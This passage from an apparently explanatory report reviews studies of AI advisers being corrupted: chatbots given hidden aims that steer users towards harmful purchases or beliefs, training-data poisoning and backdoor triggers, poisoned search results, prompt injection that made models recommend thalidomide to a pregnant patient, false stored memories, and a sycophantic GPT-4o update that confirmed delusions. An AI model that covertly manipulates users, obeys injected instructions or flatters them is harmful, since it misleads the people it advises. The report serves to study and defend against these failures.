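| Purchases: switched to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
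| Purchases: ended with the good option | 48.4% | 14.9% | 15.8% |
| Personal problems: switched to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Personal problems: ended with the good option | 65.8% | 36.9% | 39.8% |

The paper's abstract gives slightly different figures for switches to a harmful purchase (35.8% with the neutral version, 62.3% with the hidden aim), but its detailed statistics match the table. These switches include moves from one harmful option to another, which took people no further from the good option. Such moves don't affect the figures for ending with the good option, which also show a large effect.

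In Sabour and colleagues' experiment, the version with a hidden aim raised the rate of switches to harmful options above the neutral version's by 33 percentage points for purchases and 30 points for personal problems. By this measure, people were about equally easy to steer in both. The paper concludes that people are easier to manipulate about purchases, because they switched to harmful options more often, but this was also true with the neutral version.

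Part of the harm came from the loss of good advice. On personal problems, the neutral version raised the average rating of the good option from 7.2 to 8.3 out of 10. The version with only a hidden aim left that option's rating almost unchanged (6.9 before and 6.7 after) but raised the rating of the option it promoted from 5.8 to 7.2. The experiment had no group without an adviser, so it can't show how people's ratings would have changed if they had just thought longer.

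The list of tactics made no significant difference to people's choices. Sabour and colleagues conclude that a hidden aim is enough by itself, but their simpler version also had the user's scores on a personality test and instructions to consider her emotions and the weaknesses associated with her personality. The result still suggests that an operator needs no expertise in psychology, since the model can work out how to persuade people from a general instruction.

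Sabour and colleagues found that when the chatbot had the list, it invented evidence in only 3.9% of its replies about purchases and 1.9% of those about personal problems. It much more often linked the harmful option with pleasant feelings (30% and 46%) or drew attention away from drawbacks (23% and 14%). Checking only for false statements would therefore have missed most of the steering.

Few participants complained of manipulation. The researchers didn't ask directly whether people suspected a hidden motive, but they looked for signs of suspicion in written comments. On purchases, nobody in the neutral group expressed suspicion, compared with 13% of those whose chatbot had a hidden aim and 29% of those whose chatbot also had the tactics. On personal problems, the figure was below 10% in every group. Between 76% and 87% of people with a manipulative chatbot still described it as helpful.

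The experiment shows little about who is most at risk. Sabour and colleagues' statistical model included 27 terms for personal characteristics and circumstances, such as age, education and trust in AI. For purchases, only self-esteem had a statistically significant association with the outcome, and for personal problems, only a measure of commitment to social norms did. Chance alone would produce about one such result, on average, in each set of 27.

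### Everyday questions and personal profiles

In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) let 1,035 people in the United States and Britain choose from a list of everyday questions, such as whether to start investing, whereas Sabour and colleagues assigned participants a problem. Participants first rated a related belief from 0 to 100, for example that investing more money is generally beneficial, even in high-risk investments. They then exchanged five to ten messages with GPT-4o and rated the belief again.

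The researchers randomly assigned people to six groups. In four of them, the chatbot had a hidden aim, either harmful or benign, and either did or did not tailor its replies to the person's profile, which included personality, moral values and income. The harmful aims were to make people dependent on the chatbot, put productivity before well-being, extract personal data, sell things or influence opinions. Each had a benign counterpart. In the other two groups, the chatbot gave balanced advice, with or without the profile.

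People's ratings moved by 15.7 points on average, but this figure doesn't measure steering, because it counts movements in either direction and includes people who received balanced advice. The odds of moving towards the harmful belief are a more useful measure, and they were about twice as high in the groups whose chatbot had a harmful aim. If 30% of people would otherwise have moved that way, doubling the odds would raise the share to 46%. Shen and colleagues don't specify which groups they used for comparison. If these included people whose chatbot had a benign aim, some of the difference comes from steering in the opposite direction, and the difference from balanced advice would be smaller.

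The paper doesn't report the average change in each group, so readers can't tell whether using people's profiles made the steering more effective. It also doesn't separate commercial aims from the other four kinds. The researchers repeated the study on 115 people with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and found an average movement of 15.8 points, but this figure again combines all directions and groups.

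Shen and colleagues also tested whether language models could predict how much a conversation would change someone's belief. A company with an accurate predictor could choose the most persuasive version of a reply, and a regulator could use the same tool to find the conversations most likely to have misled people. Four models estimated each person's second rating from the transcript and the first rating. The correlation between predicted and actual changes ranged from 0.38 to 0.46, so the predictions gave some indication of which conversations had changed people more.

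The models were still poor at predicting how much each person would change their mind. GPT-4o did best, with an average error of 14.3 points. Predicting no change for everyone would have given an average error of 15.7 points, which is the average size of the changes. Gemini 2.0 Flash (15.9) and Llama 3.1 (16.6) did slightly worse than that. Giving the models people's profiles made little consistent difference.

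Existing tests for manipulative or deceptive language were even less useful for this purpose. Their scores were almost unrelated to how far beliefs moved, except for a general rating of persuasiveness, which had a correlation of 0.14. Shen and colleagues point out that the tests were designed for something else. A chatbot can change someone's mind with a mild suggestion that no test would flag, and its attempts to make her feel guilty can fail to change her mind.

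### Prompts, short conversations and imaginary choices

All four teams steered their chatbots with written instructions, without changing the underlying model. The experiments show what an operator could do in an afternoon by editing a system prompt, but they are weaker evidence of what a developer could do by training a hidden aim into the model. Sabour and colleagues told their chatbot it would earn 100 points for getting the user to prefer the hidden target, 50 for another harmful option and none for the good one, but they did not train the model on those points. A company could train its chatbot on actual sales from millions of conversations, which might make it considerably more persuasive. Newer models might also refuse instructions that GPT-4o accepted, or follow them more skilfully.

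The conversations were short compared with everyday use. In the first experiment by Lyu and colleagues, people had about 49 exchanges each in one session. Someone who consults the same adviser for a year gives it many more chances to influence her, but she also has more time to notice a pattern and hear other opinions. Sabour and colleagues and Shen and colleagues measured people's views only right after the conversation. The evidence on lasting effects therefore concerns moral judgements, and these experiments don't show whether a preference for a bad product would last until the person had to pay for it.

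Participants in Sabour and colleagues' experiment spent no money of their own. They imagined being a customer with a set budget, and the products had no brand names that they could look up. A real customer has her own money at stake and might search for reviews before pre-ordering a tracker from an unknown supplier, which could make her harder to steer. But the experiment also made steering harder than usual in one way, because participants saw the good option and its advantages listed on the screen before the chatbot said anything. The office worker has no such list, so a chatbot could steer her by leaving an option out.

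## Laboratory tests of corrupted training data and retrieved text

Outsiders usually can't edit a chatbot's system prompt, but they can write text that the chatbot may learn from or read. Researchers measure how much damage such text does in laboratory tests without users. They add false or malicious material to a model's training data, or to the web pages and notes it reads while answering, and record how its output changes.

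### Poison with and without a trigger

Suppose someone publishes many pages claiming that most employees who report a colleague lose their jobs. A model trained on those pages becomes more likely to produce that claim when the topic is reporting, so the office worker may get it in reply to her question. The attacker doesn't have to break into the developer's computers, because training fits the model to false sentences just as it does to true ones.

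An attacker can also tie the change to a trigger, creating a backdoor. Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025) note in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* that such an attacker typically wants the backdoor to stay hidden and to survive further training.

A backdoor works only if its trigger appears in the questions of the people the attacker wants to reach. A false claim without a trigger can affect anyone who asks about the subject, including testers. It also has to compete with true documents on the same subject. The rest of the training data does little to counteract a backdoor, because ordinary text seldom contains the trigger.

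### Why 250 documents were enough

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch to test the earlier assumption that an attacker must control a certain percentage of the training data. The models had 600 million to 13 billion parameters and learned from 6 to 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words). Larger models received more text, as is normal practice. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training text. Each document contained ordinary prose, then the trigger, then a string of random tokens.

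The backdoor was meant to make the model write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. Souly and colleagues measured the effect by perplexity, which is higher when text is harder to predict, and counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents. With 250, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, although the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

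The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the standard training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. One person could write 250 documents, but an attacker who needed 0.1% of the text, the share used in an earlier study, would have to write about 7,000 documents of this length for the smallest model and 155,000 for the largest. Collecting more text therefore doesn't make this attack harder. Souly and colleagues argue that it makes the attack easier, because a larger collection draws on more places where an attacker can publish.

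The largest model in the study was small by commercial standards, so the result may not hold for the chatbots most people use. The researchers also put the documents straight into the training data, whereas a real attacker's pages would have to survive the developer's collection and filtering. Gibberish should be easier to filter out than a fluent falsehood. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) developed a way to estimate how much planted text reaches the training data, and concluded that public comment sections are a feasible route into it.

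Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoor would survive the further training that developers do before releasing a model as a chatbot. In a separate experiment, they found that more training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. But clean data doesn't always weaken the effect of poisoning. In *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), researchers tried to give a model a preference for owls through poisoned examples, and the preference increased only when the examples contained a trigger name and the researchers had added clean data.

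### Gibberish and bad advice

Gibberish is an unusually simple behaviour to implant, because any random output will do, whatever the question. To steer the office worker away from the regulator, a model would have to detect that her question was relevant and recommend something plausible that fitted her circumstances. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviour requires more poisoned documents.

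Their experiments on fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples, came somewhat closer to a corrupted adviser. They trained Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. The attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the researchers increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. They found the same with GPT-3.5 Turbo. But this backdoor only made the model comply with harmful requests, not give bad advice to someone who had asked an honest question.

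Some bad advice may still be easy to implant. If hardly anyone has written about the deadline for reporting fraud in a particular industry, a few pages giving a false deadline would have little accurate text to outweigh. A false claim that whistle-blowers have no legal protection would have to outweigh much more.

### Medical misinformation in training data

In a 2025 *Nature Medicine* study, Alber and colleagues tested the effect of adding false claims to training data without a trigger. They simulated an attack on the Pile, a widely used collection of training text, according to NYU Langone, the New York health system where the team is based. They used AI to write false medical articles, including an invented study on the safety of opening a patient's skull without anaesthesia. Replacing 0.001% of the training tokens with misinformation made harmful answers significantly more likely.

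*Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* puts the increase at 4.8%. This is far milder than a collapse into gibberish, although the poison made up about six times as large a share of the training text as Souly and colleagues' 250 documents did for their largest model. Competition from accurate medical text may be one reason the effect was milder. Alber and colleagues measured the increase with adversarial prompts, so the figure doesn't show how often an ordinary patient would receive harmful advice.

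The poisoned models scored as well as clean ones on standard benchmarks, because these cover many subjects and false claims about a few treatments affect few of the questions. A hospital that chose a model by its benchmark scores would have had no reason to avoid the poisoned one. Alber and colleagues also developed a way to screen answers against a database of medical knowledge.

### From a false fact to a wrong decision

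A chatbot that has learned a false deadline might give it when asked directly but not use it when recommending what to do first. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) studied this difference with a guessing game about capital cities.

Tian and Rizoiu continued training eight existing models on text with 1,000 added statements about each of several countries. One copy of each model was trained on false statements, such as that the capital of France is Berlin, and another on true statements in the same positions. They then tested whether each model gave a higher probability to the true or the false capital when completing a sentence.

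In the game, a program has to pick a country's capital from eight cities. It first asks the model seven yes-or-no questions. Each question names four of the cities and asks whether the capital is among them. The program then picks the city that best fits the answers. The model isn't told that its answers feed into a decision. Because the program always follows the same rule, any change in its choices must come from changes in the answers.

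| Model | False capital preferred in direct test | False capital chosen in game, true training | False capital chosen in game, false training | Correct choices, true training | Correct choices, false training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 100.0% | 6.9% | 21.3% | 56.5% | 34.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100.0% | 1.6% | 5.6% | 88.7% | 85.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 97.2% | 1.8% | 4.9% | 91.4% | 87.6% |
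| Llama-3.2-3B | 96.4% | 2.4% | 6.8% | 84.7% | 79.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.4% | 1.1% | 2.8% | 95.8% | 88.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98.6% | 3.1% | 13.4% | 88.1% | 61.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6% | 0.3% | 2.7% | 99.4% | 96.1% |
| Kimi-Linear-48B | 95.8% | 2.6% | 6.4% | 84.2% | 78.9% |

In the direct test, the models preferred the false capital at least 95.8% of the time. In the game, false training made the program choose that capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often.

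The rules of the game account for part of this gap. Any two cities differ on four of the seven questions, so the program can pick the false capital over the true one only if at least two of those four answers favour it. But the gap also appears in the individual answers. On a single question that separated the two capitals, the smallest model's answers favoured the false one 42.4% of the time after false training, compared with 27% to 29% after true training.

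The model seems to have learned how to complete a sentence more thoroughly than it learned a fact it could use elsewhere. The direct test may also have exaggerated what the model had learned, since it compared only two cities and used sentences similar to the training text. A falsehood that a chatbot repeats whenever someone asks about it directly may therefore distort less of its advice than expected.

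False training also caused errors other than choosing the false capital. Gemma chose the correct capital 26.4 points less often, but the false one only 10.3 points more often, so most of the extra errors were other cities. This can happen when some answers fit the true capital and others fit the false one, because a third city may then fit the whole set best. Similarly, a chatbot with one false belief about employment law could give the office worker bad advice with no obvious connection to that belief.

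### Facts that passed the direct test

A correct answer in the direct test didn't guarantee correct decisions. Tian and Rizoiu repeated the experiment with 500 statements per country. After false training, the two smallest models still preferred the true capital in the direct test in 15 of 33 cases, each tested in 25 games. In these 375 games, false training switched the choice from the true capital to the false one 26 times for the smallest model and 12 times for the next smallest. By comparison, two models trained on true statements differed in this way in an average of about 3 games for the smallest model and 1.5 for the next smallest.

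The direct test did not detect these changes because it recorded only which capital was more probable. In the smallest model, training on false data had nearly eliminated the true capital's lead, but the true capital was still more probable. The absolute effect was small, about 7% of games for this model and 3% for the other.

Tian and Rizoiu also tried to repair a poisoned model by training it on the correct facts. In one version, false statements had replaced the true ones. After correction, the model ranked the true capital higher in at least 96.4% of direct comparisons, but it got only 10.8% of the games right, slightly less than random guessing would. A model that had never been trained on the false statements got 88.4% right after the same correction.

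The corrected model chose the false capitals only 25 times out of 825, so it had not gone back to them. Its answers to the yes-or-no questions had become almost uninformative, which looks more like general damage to its ability to answer such questions than a hidden belief in the falsehood. When the false statements had only been added alongside true ones, game accuracy after correction was 82.7%. The finding therefore depends on how the false statements were introduced, and it comes from three runs with one model.

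The standard benchmark again showed little effect from the false training data. After training on false capitals, Qwen3.5-9B scored 4.39 points lower on a broad test of knowledge than it had before, but only 0.31 points lower than a copy trained on true capitals. Most of the loss came from the extra training itself.

### A false story about bushfires

Invented capitals are unlike most of the misinformation a chatbot reads, so Tian and Rizoiu also used real Facebook posts about the Australian bushfires of 2019–20. The posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. Police had taken legal action against 183 people over the fires but charged only 24 with deliberately lighting them.

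The researchers trained copies of a Qwen3.5 model on the misleading posts, on corrected versions or on neutral text, then asked them for summaries, opinions and public briefings about the fires. Of the 36 answers from models trained on the misleading posts, 15 asserted that people had been arrested for arson, compared with 3 of 36 after training on the corrected posts and 1 of 36 after training on neutral text. Thirteen of those 15 answered requests that didn't mention arson. Requests for a public briefing produced the claim in seven of nine cases.

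Only seven of the 15 answers repeated the false number of 183 arrests, while others gave 133, 18 or 13. A search for 183 would have missed more than half of the false answers.

Tian and Rizoiu varied the number and the wording separately to find out which part of the posts produced the false story. Passages about "arrests for arson" led to false claims of arson arrests in 7 of 12 answers with the correct number, 24, and in 8 of 12 with the inflated number, 183. Passages that gave 183 but correctly described criminal charges led to no such claims, although 5 of 12 answers repeated the inflated number. A poisoner could therefore spread a false story using accurate figures, which would make the text harder to catch by checking the numbers.

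Models could also give the false number, 183, less often while its effect on decisions remained. The researchers asked how many people had been charged with deliberately lighting fires, then checked whether each answer exceeded 50 and whether it exceeded 100. Between an early and a late stage of training on the misleading posts, answers of exactly 183 fell from 22 of 48 to 3 of 48, but wrong decisions rose from 78 to 86 out of 96 because most answers were still far above the correct figure of 24. The misleading posts accounted for only some of these errors, since models trained on neutral text made 68 wrong decisions and those trained on corrected posts made 48.

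The 100 misleading passages in the bushfire experiment made up 1.76% of the training text, more than 1,000 times the share that Alber and colleagues used in the medical experiment. The passages came after the model's main training, when there was less other text to dilute them. Results varied between the three training runs, which produced the false story in 2, 5 and 8 of 12 answers. The experiment shows how a false story can appear in answers to related questions once a model has learned it, but it doesn't show that a few Facebook posts would teach the story to a commercial chatbot.

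### Unreliable search results

If a chatbot searches the web, a false page can affect its answer as soon as the search returns it, whereas an attacker who poisons training data may have to wait months for the next model. For chatbots that search the web, malicious text read at the time of the question is often a more pressing risk than data poisoning, according to *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II*.

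In *SafeSearch*, Dong, Guo and colleagues (2025) inserted one unreliable page among genuine search results and recorded whether the model's answer became unsafe. They tested 17 models on 300 ordinary questions, using three ways of connecting a model to a search engine. The unreliable pages contained misinformation, biased material, advertising, hidden instructions or content meant to produce harmful output.

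GPT-4.1-mini did worst, giving unsafe answers in up to 90.5% of cases when it received the results of a single search. Misinformation that was hard to verify did the most damage. Models that reason at length before answering generally resisted better, as did systems that made better use of several searches. Reminding the model that search results may be unreliable gave only limited protection. Systems based on GPT-5 did well on both safety and helpfulness, so a system can resist bad pages and still give useful answers.

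Dong and colleagues kept only test cases in which the unreliable page had already misled a trial model, and every test included such a page, so the 90.5% doesn't estimate how often web searches corrupt advice. In a separate check of ordinary searches, 4.3% of the top results came from content farms, which mass-produce shallow pages to attract advertising, or from similarly unreliable sites. When the researchers let a small model use search to answer 1,000 health questions, 46 of its yes-or-no answers changed. Many of the new answers were more accepting of risky or unproven treatments, although nobody had planted a page.

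The result also depends on what counts as an unsafe answer. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (2026) describes a test in which an answer counts as endorsing a dubious treatment even if it also tells the user to consult a doctor. This rule is sensible because an answer with a stock warning still recommends the treatment.

False data can also mislead systems that research more thoroughly. *Distributed Denial of Science* (2026) reports 450 runs in which three AI research systems could find a poisoned dataset while investigating a question. They retrieved it in 84% of runs and reached the attacker's conclusion without a caveat in about 50%. Some systems dropped the dataset because it had not been peer-reviewed. More often, systems seem to have avoided the false conclusion because the data didn't reach the final analysis, not because they detected the poisoning.

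### Injected instructions in medical conversations

An attacker can use prompt injection to give a model instructions, instead of relying on it to accept a false page as true. In *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025) simulated conversations between patients and three small commercial models. In each of 12 scenarios, they hid text urging the model to recommend an unsuitable treatment, such as ginseng for diabetes or a strong opioid for a headache. For the most dangerous recommendations, they also included invented research or clinical guidelines in the hidden text.

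The models recommended the unsuitable treatment in 102 of 108 conversations with hidden text, compared with 4 of 108 without it. Two turns later, after the patient had asked about safety, the recommendation persisted in 75 of the 108 conversations with hidden text. Claude 3 Haiku was less susceptible than the others. It refused all three times to recommend thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, to a pregnant woman, while GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite recommended it every time.

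Lee and colleagues then repeated the thalidomide scenario five times with each of three flagship models from 2025. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended the drug all five times, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 four times. None recommended it without the hidden text. Fifteen conversations are too few to estimate the rate reliably, but they show that a larger model with better safety training could still fail badly.

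The attack was stronger than one from a malicious web page, because the researchers added the hidden text to the patient's own message, as harmful software in her browser might do. The model therefore had no sign that someone else had written the text. A developer can train a model to distrust instructions in web pages, but can't train it to distrust everything its user types. Lee and colleagues tested only the models' built-in safeguards. They suggest that the main defence is to prevent the injection, because the resulting advice is hard to distinguish from normal output.

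Invented evidence may work partly because it looks professional. *Multilayered Epistemic Disruption in AI-Driven Health Misinformation* summarises a 2026 study by Omar and colleagues that used 3.4 million prompts and 20 models. The study found that existing safeguards couldn't reliably separate true medical claims from false ones in familiar clinical language.

### False memories

Hidden text normally stops affecting a chatbot when the conversation ends, unless the chatbot stores notes about its user. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a document could make a chatbot store a false note and whether the note would influence later advice. For example, a marketing page might lead the chatbot to record that the user prefers a certain brand of drink.

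This kind of attack could defeat the adviser that Giubilini and Savulescu proposed, which recommends whatever fits the user's values. If a document from the office worker's employer led the chatbot to save a note that she never wants to involve outside authorities, she might never see the note, and the chatbot would leave the regulator out of its advice while appearing to respect her wishes.

An attack of this kind works only if the chatbot stores the false note, retrieves it in a later conversation and acts on it. Pulipaka and colleagues tested each of these stages on six models released in 2026, using 500 combinations of a document and a false note about the user's preferences, beliefs or similar matters. When the models themselves decided what to store, the share of false notes they saved ranged from 64.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 99.8% for GPT-5.5. When a separate program managed the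 notes, the range was 13.6% to 86.4%.

In later conversations on a related subject, that kind of program retrieved the false note 90% to 95% of the time. Once retrieved, the note influenced between 42% (GPT-5.4) and 85% (DeepSeek V4-Pro) of conversations. Over all three stages, the attack succeeded in 41% to 74% of cases, depending on the model, but in at most 1% on unrelated subjects. A false note about regulators would therefore probably reappear when the office worker asked about her colleague but not when she asked about cooking.

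The attack also worked on the public versions of ChatGPT and Claude, which each stored the false note in 24 of 25 attempts. But the researchers tested only attacks that had already succeeded in the laboratory, so this rate can't be compared with the 64.2% for Claude.

Other experiments suggest that the design of the memory system matters as much as the model. *MemoryDojo* (2026) reports that poison affected later tasks in all five memory systems tested. Two systems retrieved it in more than 80% of later tasks, but another retrieved it in only 33%. Poison was less effective when planted after the system had stored other material. *MemPoison* (2026) found that systems that summarised new material, or broke it into separate facts, resisted poisoning better than those that stored it whole. The models in that study completed at least 91% of tasks correctly with clean memories, but poisoned memories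 shifted 55% to 67% of their answers towards the attacker's target.

Some published success rates probably overstate how often these attacks would work in ordinary use. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) reports that attempts to insert false notes into an agent's memory succeeded more than 95% of the time in an earlier study, but mostly under idealised or controlled conditions.

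Pulipaka and colleagues tried several defences that gave the model instructions. One simply told it not to store notes when outside documents instructed it to. This hardly helped GPT-5.5, which still stored 94.6% of the false notes. They then used an automated process to improve the wording. Another defence combined the simple instruction with markers that labelled outside text as untrusted. The table shows how often the models stored false notes after the researchers adapted the attack to each defence.

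| Model | No defence, original attack | Improved instructions, adapted attack | Instructions and markers, adapted attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 2.6% | 26.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 15.2% | 2.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 64.6% | 3.0% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 96.2% | 25.2% | 56.4% |

The paper's text gives 21.8% instead of 25.2% for DeepSeek with the improved instructions. Either defence almost completely protected Claude and Gemini, but neither worked well on every model. Before the researchers adapted the attack, the improved instructions cut Kimi's rate to 6.2%, so testing only the original attack would have made that defence look about ten times as effective as it was. The improved instructions still let users save notes when they asked to, so an operator could add them without making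 the memory less useful.

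## Records of everyday use and reports of real failures

In the laboratory tests, researchers corrupted the advisers on purpose. Evidence from outside the laboratory comes mostly from companies, which keep logs of real conversations and sometimes publish explanations when their chatbots go wrong.

### How many people ask for advice

According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week in April 2025. By October, more than 800 million were. Most conversations with chatbots are not about personal or moral problems. In a sample of conversations with Claude from December 2025, about 40% concerned software and 38% concerned education or careers, according to Anthropic, which makes Claude. Relationships, health, law and society each came up in less than about 8%.

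If only one ChatGPT user in 20 asked for personal advice in a given week, that would be 40 million people. This use seems to be fairly new. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had seen less use of ChatGPT for deeply personal advice even a year earlier.

These figures don't measure how many people act on the advice. In the trial by Luettgau and colleagues, three-quarters of those who had discussed a personal problem said they followed the advice they got, but they had the conversation because researchers asked them to. People who turn to a chatbot unprompted may also be asking friends, so they may not follow its advice at the same rate.

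### A week of conversations with Claude

The largest study of everyday advice is *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026). Two of its four authors work at Anthropic. They analysed 1,499,397 conversations, picked at random from a week of consumer use of Claude in December 2025, to find out how often a conversation could lead someone to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that aren't really their own, or act against their values.

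A transcript seldom shows a person's values or what she does next, so the researchers mostly measured "disempowerment potential", which is whether a conversation was of a kind that could have one of these effects. For example, if someone is deciding whether to quit her job, Claude might give her a wrong idea of her chances elsewhere, or persuade her to focus on salary when she cares more about creative work. It might also write a cover letter that misrepresents her reasons for applying, which she then sends unchanged.

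A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed conversations from the sample that were irrelevant, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user had malicious aims, leaving 110,233. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then followed detailed written instructions to rate each of these from "none" to "severe" on all three kinds of distortion. No researcher read the conversations. The table gives the results as shares of the whole sample.

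| What the chatbot could distort | Example of a severe case | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Beliefs | It confirms a delusion | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | The user trusts only its ethical guidance | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | The user hands over decisions in many areas of life | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

These rates are low partly because many of the conversations were about software. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion (a chart in Anthropic's summary shows a figure closer to 9.5%). The rate was roughly 5% for health and for society and culture, and below 1% for software. The 8% figure includes moderate cases, but it is more relevant than the 1 in 1,300 to someone who wants to know how often personal advice goes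 wrong.

In the conversations that could distort beliefs, Claude rarely invented facts. More often it endorsed what the user already thought, or gave a precise answer to a question nobody could answer, such as how likely an ex-partner was to call. Some users said that relatives or government agents were persecuting them, and Claude replied with words like "CONFIRMED". These conversations tended to escalate, with each confirmation becoming the basis for a larger claim. Chandra and colleagues simulated a similar spiral in which the user had no one else to ask. The users in these conversations could have asked someone else, but often seem not to have.

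In the conversations about values, Claude mostly judged people who weren't there. It called partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" after hearing one side, and told users to leave them. Users nearly always asked for these verdicts and rarely disputed them. In the conversations about actions, Claude usually wrote a complete script, such as a message to a girlfriend that the user sent word for word before coming back for another.

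Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that distortion had actually happened. They found users who had acted on apparently false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, or about 720. In another 0.018%, about 270, users had acted against their own values, typically by sending a message drafted by Claude that they later regretted. A common complaint was "it wasn't me". The researchers regard these rates as a lower bound, because most people who regret taking advice don't return to the chatbot to say so.

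### How reliable the ratings are

To check Claude Opus 4.5's ratings, one person rated 50 conversations on the three kinds of distortion and on four risk factors, such as emotional attachment to the chatbot. The model's ratings matched the person's 74% of the time and were within one level 96% of the time.

That is respectable agreement on a subjective question, but it isn't enough to establish the rate of something rare. There were about 1,140 severe cases of belief distortion. If Claude Opus 4.5 had wrongly marked just 1% of the 110,233 screened conversations as severe, it would have produced about 1,100. A check on 50 conversations, deliberately weighted towards severe ones, can't rule out an error rate of 1%. The count could also be too low, because in a separate test the small model discarded about 12% of the conversations that the larger one would have rated moderate or severe. Sharma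 and colleagues accept that their figures are not precise estimates.

The ratings also depend on what the researchers count as distortion. Their instructions treat a confident claim about someone's private thoughts as distortion of belief, because the chatbot can't know them. If Claude told the office worker that her colleague was certainly planning to steal more, the conversation would count as distortion even if the claim was true. That seems a reasonable rule for judging an adviser, but it measures overconfidence rather than false belief.

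The value ratings also depend on a philosophical position. Sharma and colleagues hold that people must discover their values for themselves, and that a chatbot which substitutes its own judgement risks disempowering them, however good its intentions. A user who regularly asks whether she is in the wrong and gets an answer therefore scores as moderate, even if every answer is sound. Lara and Deckers would agree with this scoring, but someone who thinks it sensible to defer to a reliable adviser would disagree, and would read the 1 in 210 as a measure of how often people want a verdict.

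### The trend and the users' own ratings

Anthropic deletes ordinary conversations after a limited time, so the researchers studied the trend in a different sample of more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down. The share with moderate or severe potential for distortion rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025, though it stayed below 10%.

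The rise roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, but it was gradual, and a new model should produce a sudden jump. People may have become more willing to discuss their troubles with a chatbot, or they may have had fewer other things to complain about. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 rated conversations are worrying and 500 are complaints about faulty code. If better models halve the complaints, the worrying share rises from 5% to 6.7% without any change in the advice. The rise also appeared within the riskiest subjects, so a shift in what people talk about can't explain all of it.

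Anthropic reports that its models have become less sycophantic with each generation. If that is right, changes in how people use Claude, or in who presses the buttons, probably explain more of the rise than Claude becoming more agreeable.

Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a higher share of thumbs up than average, for all three kinds of distortion. Approval fell well below average when users showed signs of having acted against their values. It stayed above average when they had taken on false beliefs, but users who don't know a chatbot has misled them can't mark it down for that.

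A thumbs-up or thumbs-down rates the whole conversation, so a user may have been grateful for the company and not for the verdict. Nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more cautious reply. The result still matters because companies can use these ratings as a reward in training. Sharma and colleagues tested whether one of Anthropic's reward programs favoured disempowering replies. They had Claude write 32 replies to each of 360 invented prompts that invited bad advice, then selected the replies that the program scored highest. This barely changed the share of disempowering replies, so the program was neither worsening the problem nor correcting it. The measurement is rough, because the model that graded the replies sometimes passed or failed the same advice depending on whether it ended with a phrase like "but you know best".

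### Why logs can't show that judgement got worse

In judge-advisor experiments, researchers have a person's first answer, final answer and sometimes the correct answer, but a log of everyday use has none of these. We can't tell from the log whether the man who regretted sending Claude's message to his ex-partner would have sent a worse one by himself, because it contains no similar man who wrote his own.

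Transcripts also lack the facts needed to judge the advice. When a woman describes her husband as controlling and Claude agrees, the transcript looks much the same whether he is controlling or she has left out half the story. If he is controlling, the advice may have been the best she ever got. Regret is also an unreliable sign of bad advice, because doing the right thing can be unpleasant. If the office worker spoke to her colleague and he stopped talking to her, she might well come back and complain that she should have kept quiet.

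The researchers also couldn't follow a user from one conversation to the next, so they couldn't tell whether someone who asked for a verdict in December could still reach one without help in March. They recommend interviews, studies across many conversations and randomised trials, and they have published their rating instructions so that other companies can repeat the analysis. The logs do show that the behaviour in the experiments on sycophancy also occurs in everyday use, and that people bring very serious problems to these conversations.

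### An update that flattered too much

OpenAI discovered in April 2025 that letting users' ratings influence training can contribute to harmful behaviour in a model. On 24 and 25 April, it rolled out an update to GPT-4o, the model most people used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. VentureBeat (2025) describes widespread reports of it supporting delusions and destructive ideas.

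By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night as a quick fix. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The failure lasted about five days.

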